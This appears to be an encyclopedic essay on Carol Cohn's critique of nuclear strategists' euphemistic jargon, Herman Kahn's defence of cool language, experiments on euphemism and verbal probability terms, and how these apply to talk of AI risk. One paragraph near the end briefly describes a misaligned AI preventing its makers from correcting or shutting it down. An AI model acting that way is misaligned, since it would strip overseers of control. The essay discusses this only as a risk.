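# Technostrategic Language and Euphemism in the Discussion of AI Risk

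## What Carol Cohn heard among nuclear strategists

In 1987 the American social scientist Carol Cohn gave the name "technostrategic language" to the professional speech of people who plan for nuclear war. She argued that its abstractions, acronyms and euphemisms allow decent people to prepare for the deaths of millions without thinking about the victims. A newer field studies the danger that artificial intelligence might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and its members also discuss the end of the world in technical terms. Cohn's criticism went well beyond euphemism, so whether it applies to them depends on exactly what she argued.

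In 1984 Cohn was one of forty-eight college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week summer workshop of lectures on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilian experts who move between government, universities and think tanks and supply the theory behind American nuclear policy. Afterwards the host university's center on defense technology and arms control offered her a place, and she spent a year there as a participant observer, studying the group by sharing its life. She attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. Her full account, *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, appeared in the feminist journal *Signs* in the summer of 1987. A shorter one, *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, appeared that same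 summer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Cohn wanted to understand how these men could think this way. She didn't believe they were mad or wicked; she liked many of them and found them unusually humorous, intelligent and kind. So the explanation had to be something that sane people of goodwill could pick up, and she came to think that a large part of it was the way the strategists talked. She coined the term "technostrategic" because their theory seemed to her to follow changes in weapons more than changes in politics, and because its methods (mathematical modeling, systems analysis, game theory) belong to technology.

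### Clean bombs and collateral damage

The blandness of the words struck Cohn first. A "clean bomb" is a nuclear weapon that gets most of its energy from fusion rather than fission, so it releases less energy as radiation and more as blast. Physicists need a word for this real difference, but "clean" suggests that radiation is the only dirty thing about a nuclear explosion and leaves out burns, flying glass and collapsing houses. Cohn found an extreme example of this logic in a 1956 remark by Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who commended the "humanitarian aspect" of testing hydrogen bombs a thousand times as powerful as the ones that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

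A "countervalue attack" is an attack on what the enemy values, which in practice means its cities. Strategists contrast it with a "counterforce" attack, which targets weapons and command centers. They need some such distinction because the two kinds of attack call for different missiles and invite different replies, but the word "countervalue" leaves out the people who live in the cities. "Collateral damage" refers to people killed by an attack aimed at something else. It leaves out who died and also treats their deaths as side effects, even when the attacker can foresee millions of them. One analyst told Cohn, wryly, that the Air Force does not target people, it targets shoe factories. She could not check this because the target list is secret, but he had had access to it for at least two decades, and she thought him a careful speaker.

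Cohn could compare the phrase "surgically clean strike" with casualty estimates. It refers to a counterforce attack that supposedly destroys missiles or command centers and hardly anything else. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, expected such an attack to cause 2 to 20 million immediate deaths. A 1975 Defense Department study estimated 18.3 million deaths, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, using different assumptions, estimated 50 million. By the government's own numbers, "surgically clean" is a false description, which seems worth distinguishing from a partial one like "clean bomb".

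The analysts did recognize some euphemisms. They laughed at President Reagan for renaming the MX missile "the Peacekeeper", yet they themselves called it a "damage limitation weapon". The missile was to carry ten warheads with a combined force of some 250 to 400 Hiroshima bombs. The term referred only to damage to the United States, which the MX could reduce by destroying Soviet missiles before they left the ground.

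Earlier writers had also noticed such euphemisms. In "Politics and the English Language" (1946), George Orwell observed that officials call it "pacification" when aircraft bomb defenseless villages and set the huts on fire, and said that people need such phrases when they want to name things without calling up pictures of them. In 1982 Stephen Hilgartner, Richard Bell and Rory O'Connor applied the idea to nuclear weapons and nuclear power in their history *Nukespeak*, which won them the Orwell Award from the National Council of Teachers of English. Cohn uses the word "nukespeak" too. Her case is odder than Orwell's because he was writing about people defending the indefensible to the public, while the strategists were mostly talking to each other and all knew what a warhead does. They had nobody to fool, so euphemism could not fully explain the way they talked.

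### What fluency did to the speaker

Cohn had expected acronyms to be convenient, abstract and hard on outsiders. She had not expected them to be fun. Submarine-launched cruise missiles were "slick'ems" and ground-launched ones "glick'ems". The aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, was "Kneecap", and the speakers put some derision into the name, since few of them believed that a president would reach the plane in time or that its radios would work. Cohn thought the derision useful to them: people who can make fun of an idea can go on working with it when they might otherwise have thrown it out. She also collected a whole set of homely images. A "bus" delivers the warheads, the pattern in which they land is a "footprint", and the president's annual plan for building more of them is "the shopping list". (Much of the other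 imagery was sexual, and she returned to gender in later work.)

Hawks and doves, lecturers and students, men and women all enjoyed the words, some of them ironically. Fluency also brought a feeling of control. The more of these conversations Cohn took part in, the less nuclear war frightened her, although nothing about the weapons had changed. She attributed this partly to the effort of learning a foreign language, because decoding the words left her little attention for the wars they described.

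The language also depends on who is speaking. Cohn compares two passages on the aftermath of a nuclear attack. In a novel by Hisako Matsubara that draws on survivors' memories, black and faceless figures come screaming out of the dust. In the other passage, General Robert Rosenberg, a former member of the National Security Council staff, explains the need to keep communications working in a "nuclear environment" full of electromagnetic disturbance and damaged systems. Cohn argues that the passages differ in subject, not just in vividness. Matsubara's is about people because a victim is speaking, while Rosenberg's is about command systems because he speaks as a user of the weapons. Technostrategic language, she concludes, can express only the user's standpoint. Even an analyst who believes a war would kill him speaks from the position of someone launching the weapons when he uses it.

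The comparison is somewhat loaded, because a novelist and an officer discussing radio links have different jobs. Printing a patient's diary next to a surgeon's notes would produce the same contrast. It would be telling only if the patient's pain never came up among surgeons on other occasions. Cohn claims that the strategists had no other occasion on which the victims' suffering came up, and her evidence comes from her attempts to talk to them.

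At first Cohn resolved to speak plain English, to see whether a well-informed person could hold a knowledgeable conversation without the jargon, but she could not. However complicated her questions were, the men answered as though she were ignorant or simple, and it did not seem to occur to them that she might be avoiding their vocabulary on purpose. She soon gave up and spoke of "preemptive strikes" and "subholocaust engagements", and the men began to have long, instructive conversations with her. The anecdote is weak evidence for the effect of the jargon, because Cohn does not say how many conversations she tried, and the men may also have been reacting to her as a newcomer and a woman in an almost entirely male institution.

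To be accepted among the strategists, Cohn had to speak their language, and some things could not be said in it. It had no word for "peace", for example. The nearest equivalent was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons and has nothing to do with the political or social conditions that people ordinarily mean by peace. Anyone who said "peace" came across to the strategists as a soft-headed activist.

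### The aggressor who ends up worse off

Even after learning the language, Cohn could not make sense of one passage. Writing in *The New Republic* in 1985, the columnist Charles Krauthammer imagined that the United States and the Soviet Union had each given up multiple-warhead missiles and kept only single-warhead missiles in silos, with no defensive shield on either side. Destroying one silo takes roughly two warheads, since a single one may miss or fail. An attacker must therefore use two missiles to destroy one, so Krauthammer concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed".

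If each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, an attacker who fires 200 missiles destroys 100 and has 800 left against 900. Whatever the size of the attack, the attacker uses two missiles for each one destroyed. If every missile carries ten warheads instead, each can destroy five enemy missiles, so 200 could in theory destroy all 1,000 on the other side and leave the attacker with 800. In general, a missile with *m* warheads destroys *m*/2 enemy missiles, and on this reckoning striking first is an advantage whenever *m* is greater than two. Strategists called multiple-warhead missiles "destabilizing" for this reason, and feared that in a crisis each side would feel it had to "use 'em or lose 'em".

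Cohn then considered the destruction in the passage's scenario. About a thousand nuclear explosions, each ten to a hundred times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, have devastated the country of the aggressed, while the aggressor's country is untouched. She could make sense of the claim that the aggressor is worse off only by taking missiles as the reference point, since the aggressor has fewer of them left. "Incentive" in this reasoning likewise means the prospect of having more missiles than the other side at the end, whatever political or military purpose a war might be supposed to serve. The strategists also applied "vulnerable" and "survived" to weapons, and when one warhead destroyed another from the same side, they called it "fratricide".

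Krauthammer's count of missiles shows that the aggressor ends up worse *armed*. To conclude that the aggressor is "worse off", one must also assume that nothing but missiles matters, and no one would accept that assumption if they saw it written down. A defender could reply that Krauthammer was asking whether either side could hope to disarm the other by striking first, and that an arrangement under which neither can makes war less likely and so protects the people the count leaves out. This fairly explains why anyone would do the count, but it doesn't justify the conclusion. The offending sentence is in plain English, with no jargon or euphemism.

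Finally, Cohn reports that her own thinking changed. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn. Once she grew excited about a new strategic argument for a "no first use" policy, a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war, and spent some time working out its advantages for deploying forces in Europe. A day or two later, she realized with horror that she had been collecting military reasons for not using nuclear weapons as if the moral ones were not enough. At other times she had what felt like an insight, then recognized it as something she had known before she spent time with the strategists.

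### Why blunter words would not have been enough

Cohn rejects the idea that making planners say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would solve the problem. She tries rewriting a sentence about limiting collateral damage in a counterforce attack, so that the analyst says the missiles aimed at the enemy's silos would at once murder 10 million women, men and children, and slowly kill many millions more. She allows that this might make some difference. But analysts can talk of "limited nuclear war" at least as much because the phrase refers to a model rather than an event. The model assumes that calm governments know exactly which weapons have hit which targets, can still communicate, and respond in exact proportion. It also assumes that no field commander who is losing a battle uses the small nuclear weapons at his disposal, that nobody panics, and that no public clamors for revenge.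 Under these assumptions, the war stays limited however frankly one describes the dead.

In *Signs*, Cohn writes that this abstractness makes descriptive language "nearly" beside the point. In the *Bulletin*, she calls it "utterly" beside the point, but adds that the language remains "a significant component and clue". The milder version fits the rest of her argument better. Either way, the caveat is important for applying her criticism to other fields. A bland term does not prove that the speaker has lost sight of the victims, and even someone who names them plainly may be reasoning with a model that leaves them out. She cites interviews by the psychologist Steven Kull in which some strategists showed that they knew their models did not fit the world. They said they kept using the models because other people believed in them, but they could not say who those people were.

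Cohn had a second doubt, which is harder to reconcile with her thesis. At the end of the paper she suggests that governments mostly decide about weapons for other reasons and use the strategists' reasoning afterwards as justification. She presents this as her belief and does not try to document it. If she is right, changing the language would change few decisions, and the language shapes the people who speak it much more than it shapes policy, which is a smaller claim than the one she starts with.

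The political scientist Paul Musgrave, who teaches the paper to students in Doha, accepts Cohn's observations but not her explanation of them. In *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, a 2026 lecture, he argues that people change because they want to join a powerful club, and only then come to talk like its members. He suspects that campaigners against nuclear weapons have a jargon that serves them in the same way. He also points out that the paper records one person's experience of a small, American part of the nuclear world. Cohn joined the club and learned its language at the same time, so her material is not enough to determine which explanation is right. It is also not enough to establish whether euphemisms measurably change anyone's judgment, which takes experiments.

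### The case for cool language

A quarter of a century before Cohn's paper, Herman Kahn defended the kind of talk she would object to. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) sold 30,000 copies in hardcover. According to Wang's *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (2014), Kahn wrote it mainly "to create a vocabulary" with which people could discuss strategy comfortably and easily. He and Cohn agree that the vocabulary takes the emotion out of the discussion, but they disagree about whether that is desirable.

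Kahn's argument in *In Defense of Thinking* (1962) starts with the girls whom traffickers forced into brothels in Victorian England. The trade went on there for years after other European countries had largely stamped it out, partly, according to Kahn, because respectable people could not bring themselves to speak of it. He thought horror at nuclear war similarly leads people to look away from it, even though the weapons remain and somebody has to decide what to do about them. When critics complained of the icy rationality of such work, he was tempted to ask whether they would prefer a warm, human error. The Rising Powers Initiative's *Kahn, Herman* summarizes a moral argument he added in later years, that a government that relies on deterrence and makes no plans for its failure is behaving irresponsibly and even immorally. In that period he also wanted the United States to promise never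 to use nuclear weapons first, so his cool analysis did not lead only to hawkish conclusions.

Kahn's work does not fit easily with Cohn's claim that weapons are the reference point. A well-known table in *On Thermonuclear War*, "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", ranks possible outcomes by the number of dead, from two million to 160 million, and estimates how long the economy would take to recover from each. The table counts people, and although many readers find it monstrous, a government that refuses to distinguish between two million deaths and 160 million has no reason to work for the smaller number. Christianity Today's *How to Think the Unthinkable* (2005) recounts that Kahn's detailed attention to life after a nuclear war won him the respect of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was campaigning for disarmament.

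A reviewer of Kahn's next book on the subject, *On Escalation*, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Kahn had gone from thinking about the unthinkable to explaining how to do it and perhaps get away with it. The worry is an obvious one, because a vocabulary that lets people discuss a war calmly also lets them propose it calmly. Kahn's defense neither rules this out nor requires it. He could fairly complain, though, that his critics did not always listen. Many people credit him with the word "megadeath", for a million deaths, but it does not occur in *On Thermonuclear War*. In 1982 he said that he knew of no analyst who used it, and that the peace movement used it and supposed that the analysts did too.

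Colleen Larkin, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, read Cohn's paper before becoming a specialist herself. She encountered it in 2016 as a student at Wellesley, a women's college, and took it partly as a dare to master the men's language. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) concedes that every field has its insiders' language, that nobody can study nuclear war at a high level without this one, and that some compartmentalization is probably necessary for people who have to think about the subject every day. She adds that the great majority of those who speak the language want to make nuclear war less likely.

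Larkin had read Cohn's warning in advance, but the language affected her anyway. At meetings she has caught herself losing patience with newcomers who recoil from the jargon and fall silent, and has then reflected that recoiling is probably the most normal response. She now finds "limited" and "stability" slippery because they sound reasonable, yet it is hard to say what a limited nuclear war would look like or what exactly is stable. That the warning did not protect her suggests that the effect is strong, but it also told her what to look for, so her account is hardly independent evidence. One of her stories also counts against the idea that human questions never come up among nuclear policy professionals. The nearest thing to a fistfight she has seen among them was over the civilians who would die in a "limited" exchange.

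### Questions to put to any vocabulary

Cohn's observations, together with the replies to them, suggest some questions that one can ask about the technical language of any group that deals in disasters:

1. What event does a speaker mean by the term, and which parts of that event would a stranger never guess from it?
2. When the speakers call an outcome better or worse, what are they counting?
3. Do they describe the event from the position of those who bring it about or of those whom it hits?
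4. Can a well-informed outsider make the same point in ordinary words and get a serious answer?
5. Is there something the speakers claim to care about for which they have no respectable word?
6. Does fluency make people feel safer, or more in control, than the facts warrant?
7. If the speakers replaced the term with the bluntest one available, would their conclusion change, or does the conclusion come from a model underneath?
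8. What can they distinguish with the term that ordinary speech would blur?

Kahn would have insisted on the last question, and without it the others only make a case against the word. The story of "megadeath" is a reason to add a ninth question, which is whether anyone in the field really uses the word.

### From nuclear strategy to AI

Writers on nuclear policy still work in Cohn's manner. A 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, criticizes the term "nuclear backstop", a baseball metaphor that makes a threat sound like a safety net. However, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (2023) says that people often cite Cohn's article but have done little further analysis along its lines. Nobody appears to have published a sustained critique of this kind on the vocabulary of AI risk. Two related examples concern AI as a weapon of war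 rather than the language people use to discuss AI as a threat to humanity. Ray Acheson, who draws on Cohn in writing about nuclear weapons, has published feminist papers on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (2020) presents one of them, on the relation of these weapons to gender-based violence. A reader's comment under Musgrave's lecture applies Cohn's ideas to military targeting software, whose operators, the commenter writes, no longer turn destruction into metaphor and merely validate a pattern.

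Two other pieces come close to Cohn's argument without taking it up. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes a conference on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across the board. He found the company friendly and felt as if he were attending a service of somebody else's religion. This recalls Cohn's first weeks among the strategists, though he objects that the danger is imaginary, while she objected that a real one had faded from view. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) discusses words that have a modest technical meaning and a larger everyday one, and people who benefit from the confusion. It proposes that AI researchers use "colourless" or "sanitized" language, whereas Cohn uses "sanitized" to describe the problem. Both can be right, since a word can mislead by exaggerating a thing or by minimizing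 it, so a term's emotional tone is not enough to judge it by.

People who discuss AI have adopted some of the strategists' vocabulary directly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that adapts nuclear concepts to AI, especially deterrence and stability between rival powers. "Stability" was the word Cohn found strategists using in place of "peace." But *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's center for international security, warns that equating the dangers of AI with a nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The defense intellectuals were also planning how to use a weapon, whereas most people who talk about AI catastrophe hope to prevent it and would suffer from it themselves. Some of them work for the companies that build the systems, though, and it is hard to say whether they speak from the user's standpoint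 or the victim's.

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and research. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their aims line by line, and they have no dependable way to ensure that a system will pursue the aims they intended. Researchers call this problem alignment, and they call a system that pursues other aims misaligned. A weak misaligned system is a nuisance, but one that could outwit its makers might prevent them from correcting it or switching it off, since either would keep it from achieving its aims. People might then lose control for good, or die. Some worry more about people using such systems to build weapons or seize power. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023, the heads of Google DeepMind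 and OpenAI signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so ordinary speech has no names for its varieties and stages, and people who disagree about it need short ways to say how. They ask one another how probable a catastrophe is (a person's "p(doom)"), how fast AI would go from human ability to far beyond it ("takeoff"), and whether a single drastic step could end the danger (a "pivotal act"). They also have reason to care about their words because of the risk itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists, among the ways AI could end in disaster, that people might fail to deal with the risk because they cannot talk about it properly, for instance because the subject has become a matter of party politics.

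## What experiments show about euphemisms and about numbers

Cohn relied on one observer's impressions, many of them of herself, and had no comparison group. Psychologists can supply the comparison by describing the same act in harsh and mild words and asking people what they think of it. Separate research, which began among American intelligence officers, examines what happens when experts state odds in words rather than numbers. It bears on Kahn's claim that cool language aids thought.

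### A milder word for the same act

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) ran four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants read, for example, that a woman named Emily worked at a slaughterhouse, or that she worked at a meat processing plant. They thought better of an action when the statement used the milder term. Yet they considered both kinds of statement largely true and rated speakers who used either kind as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. A speaker can therefore use a mild word to gain some approval for an action with little damage to their own reputation.

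In the fourth study, the researchers also gave some participants the facts of the event, which reduced the effect of the wording but did not eliminate it. Part of the effect may therefore come from reasonable guesses about missing facts. A meat processing plant may only make sausages, so someone who knows nothing else about Emily's job can reasonably picture a less bloody one. The effect that remains once people have the facts is harder to justify, and it is the part that matters for Cohn's strategists, who knew what a warhead does.

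Stanley and Neck (2024), in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, found across studies with 3,081 participants that people judged bribery and fraud to be less serious, and were less keen to punish the offender, when the act had a euphemistic label. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the experimenters overtly prompted participants to read the label as its plain equivalent. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) describes an experiment by the psychologists Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski, in which people supported harsh ways of questioning terrorist suspects less when the methods were called "torture" than when they were called "enhanced interrogation". The experiment in *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* used six scenarios about corporate responsibility and found that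 euphemisms raised people's opinion of ethical practices as well as unethical ones.

In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) had 38 people read short vignettes styled as news headlines. In one, a doctor asks a blood donor about his HIV status, and the donor decides to conceal it. The blunt versions used words such as "lie" where the mild ones used "conceal", and in the neutral versions nobody did anything wrong. On a severity scale from 0 to 5, participants rated the blunt versions 4.09 on average, the mild ones 3.61 and the neutral ones 0.74. The mild wording thus lowered the rating by about half a point, a seventh of the difference between the blunt and neutral versions.

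That shift is modest, and some of it may be justified, because concealing is not quite lying. A donor who declines to answer conceals his status without telling a lie. Gorodnicheva and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the paired words differed in meaning, so, as with "clean bomb", nobody can tell how much of the half point is a reasonable response to a slightly different act.

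The researchers also recorded brain activity. Blunt and mild words produced different responses between roughly 440 and 670 milliseconds after the word appeared, in a signal that many researchers associate with fitting a word into the meaning of the whole passage. An earlier signal, associated with retrieving the word's meaning, showed no reliable difference. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who read a euphemism still detect the offense but judge it less harshly. But neutral words also produced a larger late response than euphemisms did, so the signal doesn't simply measure disapproval. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were no less affected by the wording than the others. But with only 38 participants, a correlation had to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed some protective effect of enjoying such thinking.

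Not every euphemism works. *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* reports one that does not. One possible reason is that a polite word everyone uses for an unwelcome thing may come to remind people of the thing itself. In a review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude that framing is powerful but that its effects are not inevitable, since people can reframe an issue for themselves.

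### What the word does to the speaker

These experiments measured what readers thought of other people's actions, but Cohn's more disturbing claim was about the people who speak the language. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off their own moral standards so that they can do harm without reproaching themselves. One way is euphemistic labelling, which Engaging Peace's *Euphemistic labeling (Moral disengagement, part 3)* illustrates with "servicing the target" for bombing. Bandura cited a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues as support. In it, adults behaved more aggressively toward another person when the experimenters gave the assault a harmless label than when they called it aggression. This is closer to Cohn's claim than any rating of a vignette, because the people given the label also did the harm, though their situation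 was still very different from a career in nuclear planning.

*Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* compares the excuses people use in different bullying situations. Euphemistic labelling was slightly more common, by 0.10 to 0.21 standard deviations, when an audience laughed or the victim was likable than when the victim was mean or the bully was going along with a group. Moral justification (for instance, the claim that the victim deserved it) was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for a mean victim than in the other situations. Perhaps people use euphemisms when they have no better excuse. The experiment does not show that euphemisms made anyone more willing to bully.

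*Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* (Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce, 2011) also offers some physical evidence. Participants read swear words, euphemisms for them and neutral words aloud while instruments measured the electrical activity of their skin, which rises with emotional arousal. The swear words produced a larger response than the euphemisms, although the participants knew what the euphemisms stood for. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce's explanation is that people are conditioned to react to the sound of a swear word, and a euphemism with a different sound does not set off the reaction. If "mass death" worked in the same way, a strategist who said "countervalue attack" instead would react less strongly while still knowing what the term meant. However, the comparison may not hold, because children learn that swear words are forbidden and nobody learns that about "mass death".

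Speakers also have a social reason to choose one term over another. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) extended the earlier work with eight experiments and 4,828 participants. Some of the experiments used the vocabulary of American party politics. For example, one side describes a change in election law as expanding voting rights, the other describes it as reducing election security, and a neutral speaker says that it relaxes voter ID requirements and expands mail-in voting. Partisans found speakers who used their own side's wording more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than neutral speakers, and judged those who used the other side's wording to be untrustworthy and closed-minded. These results fit Musgrave's view that people first want to belong and then adopt the language. They also fit Cohn's experience of being received more warmly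 once she used the jargon.

### Whether concern grows with the number of victims

Cohn doubted that blunter words would be enough, and research on "psychic numbing" gives another reason for doubt. If every life counted equally, a person's concern would grow in proportion to the number of victims. Under numbing, each additional victim adds less concern than the one before. If concern grew with the square root of the number, for example, a million deaths would move a person only a thousand times as much as one. Some psychologists argue that concern can even fall as the number rises, which they call compassion fade.

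In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) concluded that compassion for children in need may begin to decline with the second child. They measured compassion through both self-reported feelings and physical responses. In one of their four studies, describing several children as a single unit reversed the decline. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* reports that Bhatia and colleagues found that news articles and social media posts expressed fear and anger more often when they mentioned fewer deaths.

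The decline has proved hard to reproduce. *The elusive power of the individual victim* describes two studies in which the number of people in a charitable appeal made no significant difference to readers' feelings, their willingness to donate or volunteer, or their support for a policy. It also cites a test of real direct-mail appeals that found no advantage for an identifiable victim over statistics. However, *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors* does report a decline in donations. People who saw one suffering sea turtle gave $2.90 on average, and people who saw seven gave $1.86, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. That comparison included only sixty people, and the two groups' attitudes to conservation did not differ significantly.

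Compassion fade is therefore uncertain. The weaker idea, that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, does not depend on compassion fade. If anything, the null results are examples of this weaker idea, since larger numbers brought no more concern. But these experiments are about donations for one victim or a handful, and we can't infer from them how an official would weigh two million deaths against 160 million. If feelings do lag behind the numbers, Kahn's table has some merit, because a planner can see from it that the second figure is eighty times the first without being able to feel the difference.

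### "A serious possibility"

Euphemism makes a thing sound milder than it is, whereas vague language can leave people with very different ideas of how likely it is. Sherman Kent discovered this second problem by accident in March 1951. He sat on the board that prepared the US government's National Intelligence Estimates, which had just warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". As Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the man, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

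The specialists had gone over the text of their office's twenty-ninth estimate together and agreed on every word. None of them had tried to soothe or deceive anyone. The phrase let them agree on a sentence even though they disagreed about how likely the attack was.

Kent and a colleague tried to assign fixed meanings to expressions of probability. They began with eleven expressions, decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7. Many colleagues resisted. Kent called them the "poets", and one of them replied that Kent was giving language a bogus precision.

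Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* shows that even people who write and read expressions of probability for a living agree on the meaning of only some of them. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, and counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of them put it within ten points of the most common answer. For "probably", the analysts' most common answer was 75 percent, and 90 percent of them were within ten points of it. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60 percent, and only 49 percent of analysts were within ten points. Specialists may not notice which expressions they disagree about.

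Official lists of probability terms are now routine in American intelligence, according to a CIA review of the book *War and Chance*. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) tested lists based on evidence of what people already took the terms to mean. People understood these lists better than the ones in use at the US National Intelligence Council, Britain's Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel.

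### What rounding costs

The "poets" had a serious argument that precise odds are pointless if the forecaster has no precise knowledge. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this argument with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters gave percentages in answer to 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of the range that a verbal category would cover, and measured how much accuracy the forecasts lost.

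They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Readers can infer little more from phrases like "we judge that" than that something is more likely than not, so these phrases give only two categories, with midpoints of 25 and 75 percent. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence give three, and the official American list has seven. The average increase in error was as follows.

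| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2 percent each year) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding increased the superforecasters' error scores by enormous percentages partly because those scores were so low to begin with. A correct forecast made at 95 percent has an error score of 0.0025. Rounding it to 75 percent raises the score to 0.0625, which is 25 times as much but only 0.06 higher in absolute terms. For most people, using a well-made list of seven terms reduced accuracy very little. The serious losses of accuracy came from the looser language that officials often use instead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for instance, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put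 the chance of success at about 30 percent but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to be encouraging.

Precision near zero matters especially for unlikely disasters. The official list has narrow categories at both ends of the scale, and when Friedman and colleagues tried seven equal categories instead, the superforecasters' average loss rose from 6.1 to 40.4 percent. But when ordinary forecasters gave probabilities below about 14 percent, rounding made their average score slightly worse and their median score slightly better, and under another common scoring rule it improved both. A small exact number is therefore useful from a forecaster with a proven record, but may be of little use from anyone else.

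That record is easier to build than one might expect, because practice and an hour's training predicted who gained from precision, while education and mathematical ability did not. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories, the number Kent had abandoned as too many. But the average forecast looked only 76 days ahead, and every question had an answer that judges could check. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, so the tournament can't show that percentages are better than words for forecasting it. The comparison was also simulated, since no one actually forecast in words. It probably understates how much is lost by using words in one respect, because it assumes that readers know which range a term stands for, and Kent's colleagues did not.

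*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals on the effects of stating probabilities as numbers. Participants who had to make a decision were less willing to support risky actions when they received probabilities as numbers, and more open to gathering further information, so the study does not support the fear that numbers make officials reckless. It does support the fear that numbers give estimators false assurance, because participants who had to estimate the probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were poor estimators.

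### From volunteers to specialists

Most participants in the euphemism experiments met a term once, in a story about a stranger. For the results to hold for people who use a term every day, it would have to keep sounding mild after thousands of repetitions. It might stop sounding mild, as "special needs" seems to have done, although the nuclear vocabulary evidently had not lost its effect on Cohn when her fear faded. The effect would also have to persist in people with expert knowledge. Walker and colleagues found that facts weaken it, but they supplied the facts along with the question. Cohn suggested that what bombs do to people no longer came to the strategists' minds, not that they had forgotten it. A fact that someone could recall if asked may weaken the effect less than one they have just read.

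Expertise does not reliably prevent errors of judgment. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found flaws in how they judged uncertainty. Two minutes of training significantly reduced these flaws, which is encouraging about overconfidence but doesn't show whether a warning would work as well against euphemism. Cohn's warning did not protect Larkin, who in 2025 listed as a question for future research whether sanitized language might make decision-makers more willing to use nuclear weapons. Experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser are related to this question, but they varied how officials learned the odds rather than how they learned about deaths.

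In a direct test, researchers would give officials the same strike plan with the same casualty estimate, call the deaths "collateral damage" for half the officials and "civilians killed" for the rest, and compare how many in each group approved the plan. This would still measure only how officials respond to wording given to them. To test what Cohn thought had happened to her, researchers would have to follow newcomers through their training, and preferably have some of them learn the same strategy in plain words.

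The experiments so far support much stronger conclusions about audiences than about speakers. A mild term usually makes people think somewhat better of what it names, even when they know the facts, and they seldom think worse of the speaker for using it. A harmless-sounding label can make a person more willing to do harm in a laboratory, and a euphemism can be less upsetting to say aloud. But the evidence that years of using such language weaken a specialist's moral sense is still mostly the testimony of people like Cohn and Larkin.

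## P(doom): one number for many possible disasters

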